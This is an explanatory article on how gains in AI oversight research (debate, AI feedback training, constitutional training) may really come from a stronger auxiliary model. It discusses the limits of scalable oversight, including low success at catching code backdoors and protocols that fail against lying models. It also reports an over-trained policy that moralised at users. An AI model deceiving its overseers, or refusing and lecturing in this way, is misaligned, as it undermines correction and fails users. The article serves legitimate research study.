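# When safety gains come from a stronger auxiliary model rather than the method

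## How an added model can be mistaken for a better method

AI oversight means checking what AI systems do and correcting them, both during training and after release. When developers first trained language models on feedback, people wrote the sample answers and said which of two replies they preferred. Researchers now hand much of the work of oversight to other AI models, partly because models are cheaper. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more and the same judgement from a leading model at under a cent. Another reason is that a person often cannot tell whether a long program or a hard proof is right, and a second model may be able to point to the flaw.

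A study of a new oversight technique often changes two things at once. It introduces a method, which is the procedure whose value the study is meant to show, such as a debate protocol or a set of written principles. It also adds an auxiliary model, which is neither the system under oversight nor part of the baseline. If the combination beats the baseline, readers tend to credit the method, even though some or nearly all of the improvement may come from the auxiliary model being more capable than anything in the baseline.

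*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists the failure to identify the sources of empirical gains as one of four common problems in the field. One of its examples concerns the LSTM, a type of neural network that dates from 1997. A series of papers had reported better results from newer, more complicated designs. When other researchers compared the designs under equal conditions, the plain LSTM performed best, because the reported gains had come from more careful tuning of the training settings. In oversight research, the overlooked source of gains is often an entire added model with knowledge of its own.

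### What the added models do

The models' roles resemble those in a restaurant kitchen. The policy, the model under training or oversight, is like an apprentice cook. A teacher is a model whose written answers another model learns to imitate, like a head chef who cooks a dish for the apprentice to copy. A feedback model picks the better of two answers, like a taster comparing two of the apprentice's soups, and its choices become training data. Some papers call the feedback model a critic, but here a critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer and reports them, like a colleague who points out that the sauce has split.

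The judge, which may be a person or a model, gives the final verdict on an answer or an argument. A monitor reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour. The evaluator is the model or test that scores the final result of a study.

Suppose a restaurant owner starts having soups tasted two at a time, and in the same week hires a famous chef to do the tasting. The soup improves, perhaps because of the paired tasting, but the chef might have improved it just as much by writing down a recipe.

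### Four common procedures

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. People used to write most of these examples. According to Lambert, stronger models now produce better ones than most human writers can supply at scale, so an SFT stage often already includes a teacher model.

AI feedback training (RLAIF) uses preferences instead of examples. A feedback model compares two answers and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This stage usually follows SFT, so one pipeline can contain a teacher and a feedback model of quite different strength.

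In debate, two models argue before a judge who decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game, so each debater gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal relies on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle that last point without weighing everything there is to know about the two places.

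Consultancy is the one-sided baseline for debate. A single model argues for an answer, and the judge questions the model before deciding. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose, which is close to ordinary use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person using a chatbot must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

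In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn that ordinary consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because some consultants are assigned to argue for wrong answers. They also used a simpler baseline, in which the judge answers the question with no help from a stronger model. If a debate between strong models raises the judge's score above this baseline, the gain is hard to interpret, because the debate gives the judge both a procedure and access to the strong models' knowledge.

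### Splitting the gain in two

A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let S(m, a) be the score in a study, where m is 1 if the method is in use and 0 if it is not, and a is the auxiliary model: none, weak or strong. The gain that a study typically reports is S(1, strong) − S(0, none). Adding and subtracting S(0, strong), the score with the strong model but without the method, gives:

S(1, strong) − S(0, none) = [S(0, strong) − S(0, none)] + [S(1, strong) − S(0, strong)]

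The first bracket is the gain from the auxiliary model without the method, and the second is the gain from adding the method while keeping that model fixed. Both brackets contain the score S(0, strong), which is the auxiliary-alone baseline.

Suppose a weak judge scores 60 on a set of exam questions unaided. A strong model scores 75 by answering the same questions itself. The judge then watches the strong model debate a copy of itself, and scores 78. The reported gain is 18 points, of which 15 come from the strong model and 3 from the debate.

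If the study leaves out the strong model's score of 75 alone, readers can't tell how much of the gain from 60 to 78 came from that model and how much came from the debate. The strong model could have scored only 60 alone, in which case the debate added all 18 points, or it could have scored 82, in which case the debate did 4 points worse than the strong model by itself.

The plainest use of an added model depends on its role. A strong critic can give the verdict instead of writing a critique for someone else to weigh. A strong feedback model can write the example answers for SFT. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) used that comparison and traced the gains of the reinforcement learning stage almost entirely to feedback models stronger than the teachers that wrote the SFT answers. The second bracket also describes only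 one pairing of method and model. A method that adds 3 points to a strong model may add more to a weak one, or nothing, and finding out requires testing more combinations.

Some experiments separate the method's contribution from the added model's. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) had a student model attempt problems with checkable answers up to ten times each. In one condition, the student simply tried again after a failure. In another, it wrote itself feedback first, and in a third, it received feedback from the best available teacher for that student. The table gives the average rise in accuracy from the first attempt to the tenth, in percentage points, on two of the four benchmarks.

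| Condition | Olympiad mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again, no feedback | 20.7 | 17.8 |
| Feedback from the student itself | 24.7 | 23.8 |
| Feedback from the best teacher | 36.9 | 35.1 |

More than half of the 37-point gain in mathematics in the bottom row came from extra attempts. Written feedback added 4 points, and using a better model to write it added another 12. The 12 is probably a slight overestimate, because the best teacher for each student was picked after seeing the results, so some of the gain is luck. A study that reported only the bottom row would seem to show that written feedback produced all 37 points. A good teacher did not guarantee a gain either, since across all the pairings the gain depended more on which model received the feedback than on which model gave it.

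The judge's own knowledge can cause a similar confusion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, controlled for it by asking judges for their answers both before and after the debate. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Because the comparison controls only for what the judges already knew, the 16-point gain includes any effect of Claude Opus 4.5's knowledge as well as the effect of the debate method.

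The consultancy condition in the same study partly separates the effect of the method from that of the model, because the consultant was also Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges' accuracy in that condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so contact with a strong model was not enough by itself to raise it. The comparison still gives debate an advantage, because a judge in consultancy hears only one side, which is wrong half the time.

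A stronger auxiliary model does not always raise the score, so it can make a method look worse than it is as well as better. When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with a strong consultant more often whether or not it was right.

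### Why the split matters for oversight

Oversight researchers have a particular reason to care which component produced a gain, even though few users do in many other fields. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Its methods are meant for a time when no trusted supervisor, human or machine, is stronger than the system it oversees. That time is still partly hypothetical, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. The evidence comes from experiments, where the experimenter can nearly always find a stronger model to help.

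Suppose the strong model in the invented example is a trusted supervisor, more capable than the policy. Once the policy is itself the most capable model available, no such supervisor exists, and the 15 points are lost. The other 3 may be lost too, because the study measured them with the strong model in place.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) considered only cases where the overseen system is stronger than the overseer, since otherwise a trusted, stronger overseer is already available and the problem does not arise. To test how oversight changes as the gap widens, they set language models against each other in four games and measured the gap in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player would win about one game in eleven. They estimated that oversight at that gap would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate,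 but only 10.0% of the time when the task was to find a backdoor hidden in code. Both figures already allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, and both fall further as the overseen system improves. A result obtained with a supervisor stronger than the policy is weak evidence of how a method would perform under these conditions.

Sandwiching is an experimental design that excludes the stronger supervisor by rule. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who may only grade the outcome at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version, with an answer key in place of the experts, on exam questions and on reading comprehension under a five-minute limit. People who could question the model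 in a chat beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points and the model's own scores by about 10.

The strong model here is the system under oversight, not an added one, but the same arithmetic applies. The combined gain is 36, and people contributed roughly 10 beyond the model's own answers. The scores come from only four participants per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant in each group whose unaided accuracy was far above the rest, which makes the 36 look larger.

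Debate best illustrates a serious objection to using the auxiliary-alone baseline as the standard. In a real application, the debaters would be copies of the system under oversight, so they would still be strong but might not be honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the strong model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly answer truthfully, so OpenTrust would score higher than any protocol with a weak judge, although it provides no oversight. If OpenTrust, which is S(0, strong) in the notation above, scored 75 and a debate scored 73, the second bracket would be negative, but the debate could still be the better safeguard against a model that lies.

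Their remedy is to measure something other than accuracy. The agent score difference compares how far a judge believes a model that argues for the true answer with how far the judge believes one that argues for the false answer:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge gives a truthful model a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be. In a small trial with 100 questions and a single judge model, debate did best on this measure, and consultancy did worse than the judge alone. The lying models were ordinary models instructed to defend a wrong answer, so they may be a poor guide to a model whose own goals lead it to deceive.

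The objection limits what the split can prove, but the split is still necessary. To show that a method raises accuracy, researchers need to compare it with the auxiliary model alone. If they also claim that the method protects against a dishonest model, they need to test it with a model that is dishonest, because high accuracy with a cooperative model doesn't show that the method provides this protection.

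Sometimes, though, the combined gain is exactly what the user wants. Lambert describes laboratories that train a large model for internal use and use it to improve their other models, and developers of open models who get training data from stronger commercial ones. A company that runs a small, cheap model and has a larger one it trusts can use the larger one as a teacher, feedback model or monitor for as long as both exist. For that company, 78 against 60 is the right comparison, and its customers don't need to know where the 18 points come from. The source still matters for the budget, because each debate calls the strong model several times per question. If one call already gives 75, the company is paying for all the other calls to gain 3 points.

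## AI feedback training with a weak teacher and a strong feedback model

By early 2024, many developers of open models were turning raw language models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by AI feedback training, using GPT-4 as the feedback model. Models trained with both did clearly better than models trained with SFT alone, which looked like good evidence that AI feedback training helped.

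But the two stages relied on different models. Popular collections of example answers, such as ShareGPT, Alpaca and UltraChat, contained text from GPT-3.5, while the preferences came from the stronger GPT-4. In February 2024, Sharma and colleagues tested having GPT-4 write the example answers too. Their study is still the clearest demonstration that a stronger auxiliary model can explain a method's apparent gain, though later experiments have narrowed the conclusions it supports.

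### The pipeline and its two losses

The policy starts as a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to answer requests. In the SFT stage, it receives prompts x with a teacher's answers y, and training lowers this loss:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives the teacher's exact answer, and E is the average over all examples. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has two tokens and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.1 and the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. Raising the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.9. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is good, so the result depends heavily on the teacher.

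In the feedback stage, each pair consists of a preferred answer, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l. Older versions of the pipeline used these pairs to train a separate reward model, which scored answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's scores. Sharma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. DPO computes an answer's score from how far the policy has moved since SFT:

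r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

L_DPO = −E[log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l))]

π_SFT is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood after SFT, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start, the policy and its copy are identical, so both scores are zero and σ is 0.5. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was after SFT and the rejected answer less likely. The constant β, which was 0.05 in this study, sets how much each change counts. If the preferred answer doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, σ rises only to 0.517, so training keeps pushing the two apart.

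A strong model provides much more information as a teacher in SFT, where it writes whole answers that are often hundreds of tokens long, than as a feedback model, where it only chooses between two answers. Making that choice can still take more compute than writing an answer, because the feedback model has to read the prompt and both candidates first.

### Three comparisons

Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, and used the same prompts in every condition. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The feedback-trained models used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the other 90% for feedback, while the SFT-only models used all of them for SFT. The small SFT share reduced performance little, because in a trial with Llama 7B performance barely improved beyond the first 10% of the examples.

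Each feedback pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the policy after SFT. Developers more often draw both answers from the policy, but the researchers wanted to give feedback training its best chance, and mixed pairs produced better models. The feedback model was GPT-4 or Claude. The researchers tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, in which an evaluator compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

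With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, feedback training worked as well as its reputation suggested. It beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, often by more than 10 points of win rate. The exception was Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback.

The researchers then dropped the feedback stage and had the strong model write the example answers. SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the full pipeline with GPT-4's feedback for every base model, and the result was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 in both roles. In the notation above, S(0, strong) was at least as high as S(1, strong), so the method added nothing beyond using the strong model as the teacher.

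Finally, the strong model wrote the SFT answers and one answer in every pair, then labelled the pairs. This pipeline did little or no better than plain SFT on the strong model's answers to all the prompts. With Claude as the strong model and Llama 7B as the model being trained, it did worse.

The study used only GPT-4 and Claude as feedback models, so it never tested a weak one. It shows that a strong teacher can replace feedback training, but not that feedback training works only when the feedback model is strong.

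### Why imitation kept up

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues built a toy problem known as a bandit, in which a policy picks one of 100 actions and each action has a fixed reward. The teacher's picks cluster around the 80th percentile of reward and the student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's picks. Another learns from feedback on 500,000 pairs of the student's own picks, with the true reward deciding each pair. A reward function r, fitted to those labels, then reweights the student's choices:

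new probability of a ∝ old probability of a × exp(r(a)/β)

β is 0.1 here. If rewards ran from 0 to 1, the exponential could favour the best action over the worst by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Even so, an action that the student originally took once in a billion tries would remain rare. Such actions also hardly ever appear in the pairs, so their fitted rewards are close to guesses. Feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward. A lower β would push harder towards actions with high fitted rewards, including those whose fitted rewards are wrong.

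This outcome depends largely on the starting positions. If the student had sometimes picked actions above the 80th percentile, feedback could have reinforced them and made the student better than the teacher.

The bandit is a fair picture of the condition in which GPT-4 labelled answers from GPT-3.5 and the policy, because no answer of GPT-4's quality was in the data. It doesn't explain why feedback added so little when GPT-4 had written half of the answers in the pairs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, offer a better explanation for that case. They analysed DPO with a fixed set of preferred answers and rejected answers that come from the policy itself. At the first training step, the gradient of the DPO loss, which sets the direction of the update, is:

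−(β/2) E[∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)]

When the policy wrote y_l, the second term averages to zero, because the gradients from a fair sample of the policy's own answers cancel out. This leaves the SFT gradient on the preferred answers, multiplied by β/2. Pan and colleagues prove that, apart from a term that holds the policy near its starting point, this stays approximately true during training if β is small and the policy keeps supplying new rejected answers. The pairs of GPT-4 and policy answers are close to this setup. If GPT-4 usually preferred its own answer, which seems likely, the feedback stage was mostly further imitation of GPT-4.

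Pan and colleagues also tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT. One copy learned to imitate the best available answers, and another learned through DPO to prefer those same answers to its own. The table gives their scores on AlpacaEval 2, TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
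|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| DPO with the same answers preferred | 37.6 | 58.0 | 79.7 |

Imitation alone produced more than 90% of the gain on all three tests. This result comes closest to replicating the 2024 finding, using newer models and tests that don't all depend on an AI evaluator's preferences.

The policy also limits how much feedback can help. Llama 7B had gained so little that Sharma and colleagues suspected its own answers made poor training pairs, so they swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama 7B reached a win rate of 45.0% on its own data and 47.6% on Mistral's, while Mistral 7B reached 71.1% on its own data and 68.5% on Llama's. The gap between the two models was over 20 points with either dataset, so the base model mattered far more than the source of the answers.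 Cupiał and colleagues found the same with written feedback.

### Was the evaluator neutral?

In every condition, the evaluator was the feedback model with the same prompt template. Sharma and colleagues argued that this should have favoured feedback training, which optimises for exactly the preferences the test measures. If so, the success of plain SFT is even more striking.

Later evidence points the other way. The evaluator was also the teacher in the winning SFT condition, and in *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that evaluators favour models trained to imitate their answers. They trained copies of Mistral 7B on 30,000 answers from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then had both of those models judge the results. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under the two judges. A student that won 60%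 of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge would average 50%, so its score would be 20%.

The average score was 23.6% after SFT on a judge's answers and 5.2% after DPO on a judge's preferences. A model trained to imitate a teacher picks up the teacher's style and formatting, which the teacher then rewards when it is also the evaluator. In the 2024 study, this bias would have helped SFT on GPT-4's answers more than it helped feedback training on answers from GPT-3.5 and the policy.

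The size of the effect there is unknown. Li and colleagues found almost no leakage with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, and the bias should matter less when GPT-4 wrote answers for both conditions. An evaluator unrelated to either the teacher or the feedback model would have settled the question. The GSM8K scores in the table offer some reassurance because they depend on whether the answers are correct, not on their style.

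### Preference training without a strong feedback model

Some early results fit poorly with the idea that feedback training only passes on a stronger model's ability. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes AI feedback training that outperformed supervised fine-tuning baselines even though the feedback model was no larger than the policy. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which AI feedback training also worked when the feedback model and the policy were fine-tuned from the same starting point.

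*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) presents the most serious challenge. Its hypothesis is that preference training can work from the difference in quality between two answers, even if the policy could write something better than either. A small experiment illustrates this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 of them per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the policy had learned to write more headings and went far past three. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1.

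Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers had used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and preferences from GPT-4o. They kept the prompts and the starting policy, but took every preferred answer from a 3-billion-parameter model and every rejected answer from a model in the same family half its size. They used no feedback model because they always counted the larger model's answer as the better one. The 3-billion-parameter model was about as capable as the starting policy, averaging 57.5 across 11 benchmarks compared with the policy's 57.2.

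| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (policy after SFT) | 57.2 |
| Strong models' answers, GPT-4o's preferences | 63.0 |
| Small models' answers, GPT-4o's preferences | 62.9 |
| Small models' answers, larger model always preferred | 63.4 |

The last two rows give the comparison that the 2024 study lacked. With the answers held fixed, replacing GPT-4o with a rule about model size did not hurt the results, so the gain of about 6 points can't come from a strong feedback model's ability. DPO with the small model's answers also beat SFT on answers from a model with 72 billion parameters. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the policy had already been trained to imitate answers from people and from GPT-4o, so another round of imitation could improve it less.

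The same fact makes the results hard to reconcile with those of Sharma and colleagues, who found that feedback added almost nothing after SFT on a strong teacher's outputs. The later study used a newer base model, about six times as many prompts and a broader set of tests, any of which might explain the difference.

Other groups have found the same contrast between imitation and preference training. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), SFT on answers from a 4-billion-parameter model made two 8-billion-parameter policies worse, while preference training on the same data improved them. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that reason at length before answering. SFT lowered the policy's mathematics scores when the reasoning came from a weak model and raised them when it came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, but DPO gave similar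 gains with either source. A stronger source of preferred answers did help on science and programming questions, although all the training problems were mathematical.

Lee and colleagues also varied whether the preferred and rejected answers were correct. All four combinations, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones, raised the policy's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. In that setting, a feedback model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly would have added about one percentage point to the score.

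Choosing the preferred answer by model size doesn't always work, though. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained a small model, OLMo2-1B, on pairs of answers from several model families, always preferring the larger model's answer. Its average score fell by 0.14 points, but rose by 4.80 when it was trained on the original data, for which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models.

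Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as in quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who guessed which answer was preferred from the bullet points alone would be right with this probability:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 |p_c − p_r|

If a stylistic habit appears in 80% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones, guessing which answer is preferred from that habit alone is right 75% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't change that. The policy can lower its DPO loss by learning the habit without learning to answer better. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated preferred from rejected mathematics answers.

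Mixing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four policies that Curci and colleagues tested. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The judged data still did much better, and the judge may have contributed to that. But the judged data also came from a different collection of answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training an open model on both kinds of preference data produced complementary gains.

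### Do stronger teachers teach better?

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as the teacher improved every policy in the 2024 study, but a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every base model, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B.

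GPT-4 came last in a separate comparison of seven teachers. Its student averaged 5.7% on two tests of instruction following, compared with 16.2% for the student of the best teacher, Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers hurt its student's scores, since AI evaluators tend to give longer answers higher scores. The evaluators were also GPT models, so having a teacher and evaluator from the same family doesn't guarantee a student a high score.

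Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to compatibility between teacher and student, and compare a large teacher's answers to a university textbook given to a primary school pupil. They measure compatibility by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers before training. A high loss means the student would be unlikely to produce those answers itself. Combining this measure with a score for answer quality predicted the best teacher better than almost all the alternatives they tried.

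Geng and colleagues found a more consistent pattern when their 8-billion-parameter policy imitated models from the Qwen 2.5 family. Its results improved steadily with the teacher's strength, and only teachers stronger than the policy helped. Their policy was larger and had already been through SFT, so it may have been better able to learn from a strong model's answers. Either way, leaderboard rank alone doesn't show how much a model will help as a teacher, and an experimenter has to train on its answers to find out.

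### Human feedback, fresh answers and safety

Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback, whose advantage over SFT is well documented. People find it easier to choose between two detailed answers than to write one, and paid writers working quickly may write worse answers than they would prefer to read. A language model can write a long answer as easily as it can judge one. The two kinds of feedback also have different errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as consistent but biased.

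The study also tested only one form of preference training. The researchers collected all the pairs in advance, and half of the answers came from the teacher, so the policy never received feedback on what it wrote as it improved. The older algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has the policy write new answers throughout training and scores them with a reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared it with DPO on identical preference data, and PPO scored 1.3 points higher on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Feedback training might therefore have done somewhat better against SFT with a different algorithm, but these differences are small compared with the 10-point gains that a stronger teacher could match.

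The models are also old. The strong ones were the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the first version of Claude, and the policies included the original Llama. Sharma and colleagues suggested that the base models of the time may have responded poorly to feedback. Geng and colleagues obtained larger gains from a newer base model, which is consistent with that explanation.

The result is more directly relevant to chatbot quality than to safety. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and a model can score highly on it while following dangerous ones. Sharma and colleagues did not test refusals, honesty under pressure, or the harmlessness that training on a written constitution is meant to produce.

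## Constitutional training and the model that applies the principles

Constitutional training replaces human judgements about harm with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model applies when it criticises, ranks or classifies answers. In the original version, which Anthropic published in December 2022, the model largely supervised itself and no stronger outside model took part, so the improvement could not have come from one. Several later pipelines do use a stronger outside model.

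Even in the original method, a large language model has to interpret and apply the principles. That model has already learned a great deal about what people consider harmful, and it might make many of the same judgments if told only to prefer the safer answer. It is hard to say how much the written principles add, because few experiments have changed only the principles.

### The original procedure

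In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started with a helpful-only model, which had learned from human feedback to be useful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They then asked the model to point out what was harmful in its own answer (the critique) and to rewrite the answer without the harm (the revision). In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. In its critique, the model says that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and it then revises its answer to advise against it.

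Each principle was a pair of requests, one for a critique and one for a revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles, many of them similar, and drew one at random for each of four rounds of revision. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train a pretrained model on the revisions from every round and on the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary prompts.

In the second stage, a feedback model takes the place of human raters. The SFT model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. The feedback model, usually a plain pretrained language model, reads them as options A and B together with one principle, again drawn at random from 16. One of these asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities that the feedback model gives to the two letters become the label:

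label for A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If A gets a probability of 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is 0.75. These graded labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. The researchers used 182,831 of them and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a preference model, which served as the reward model for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the final model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. Part of that advantage comes from a change in criterion, because the crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the people who produced the older labels had probably favored evasive answers.

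All the models came from one series, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The helpful-only model acted as a teacher and had received human feedback training that the pretrained model lacked, but it was not a larger or newer model from outside the series.

### What the first ablations found

An ablation removes or varies one part of a method to see what it contributes. Bai and colleagues ran one on the number of principles used for revision, scoring the revised answers with a preference model trained on human judgements of harm. More principles did not raise the scores. The researchers used all 16 anyway because the revisions became more varied, which they expected to help reinforcement learning, although they didn't measure this.

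The result provides little information about what the principles contain. Many of the 16 were roughly equivalent, and a single one was enough to tell the model to remove harmful content. The labelling stage was similar, because the feedback model based each label on a single principle of a sentence or two.

In another ablation, the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision straight away. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they had written a critique first, but for large models the critique made almost no difference. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, so it apparently needed only the instruction to rewrite. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

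The third test measured how well models could judge which of two answers was more helpful, honest or harmless. It used 438 pairs of answers, about half of them written to be harder than an earlier set. Accuracy rose with model size, and larger models gained more from reasoning step by step before choosing. At 52 billion parameters, their accuracy approached that of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The question format was the same at every size, so the improvement came from the models.

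Weaker evidence suggests that the wording of the principles also matters. Too much reinforcement learning produced a policy that scolded users and told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, but the researchers judged this by reading samples.

### Larger labellers and graders

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, directly tested the effect of the feedback model's size. They had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The largest agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

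They then trained the smallest model to write such summaries, once with the largest model's labels and once with labels from a model of its own size. People preferred the policy trained with the largest labeller to the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with the smaller labeller. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A 15-point drop in label accuracy therefore lowered the win rate by only about 3 points. One plausible reason is that the reward model learns from thousands of labels, so errors in different directions partly cancel out.

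A change of method made more difference than the larger labeller. Instead of training a reward model on the labels, Lee and colleagues had the small labeller rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The score for a summary y of a post x was the average rating, weighted by the labeller's probability for each number:

s(y | x) = 1·P(1 | y, x) + 2·P(2 | y, x) + … + 10·P(10 | y, x)

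After rescaling, this score served as the reward. The resulting policy beat the SFT baseline 74% of the time, and people preferred it 60% of the time to the policy trained on the same labeller's pairwise choices. Because the labeller was the same size for both policies, its ability can't explain the improvement over pairwise training.

These comparisons cover only summarisation. For harmless dialogue, the researchers used only the largest labeller, and the resulting policy gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human feedback and 64% for the baseline. A labeller that judges summaries correctly 63% of the time might do much more damage in safety training, where its errors could all favour the same kind of bad answer.

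Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tested this more directly at OpenAI. They objected that general principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave too much to the model's discretion. Their method breaks a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about a single answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgemental language. A model called the grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the method adds these probabilities to an ordinary helpfulness reward:

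total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

A simple fit sets the weights w so that ideal answers score higher than mediocre ones, and mediocre ones higher than unacceptable ones. If "judgemental" had a weight of −2 and the grader gave it a probability of 0.9, the answer would lose 1.8 points.

The researchers tried graders of four sizes with the same rules. They measured accuracy against their own labels for 518 answers.

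| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

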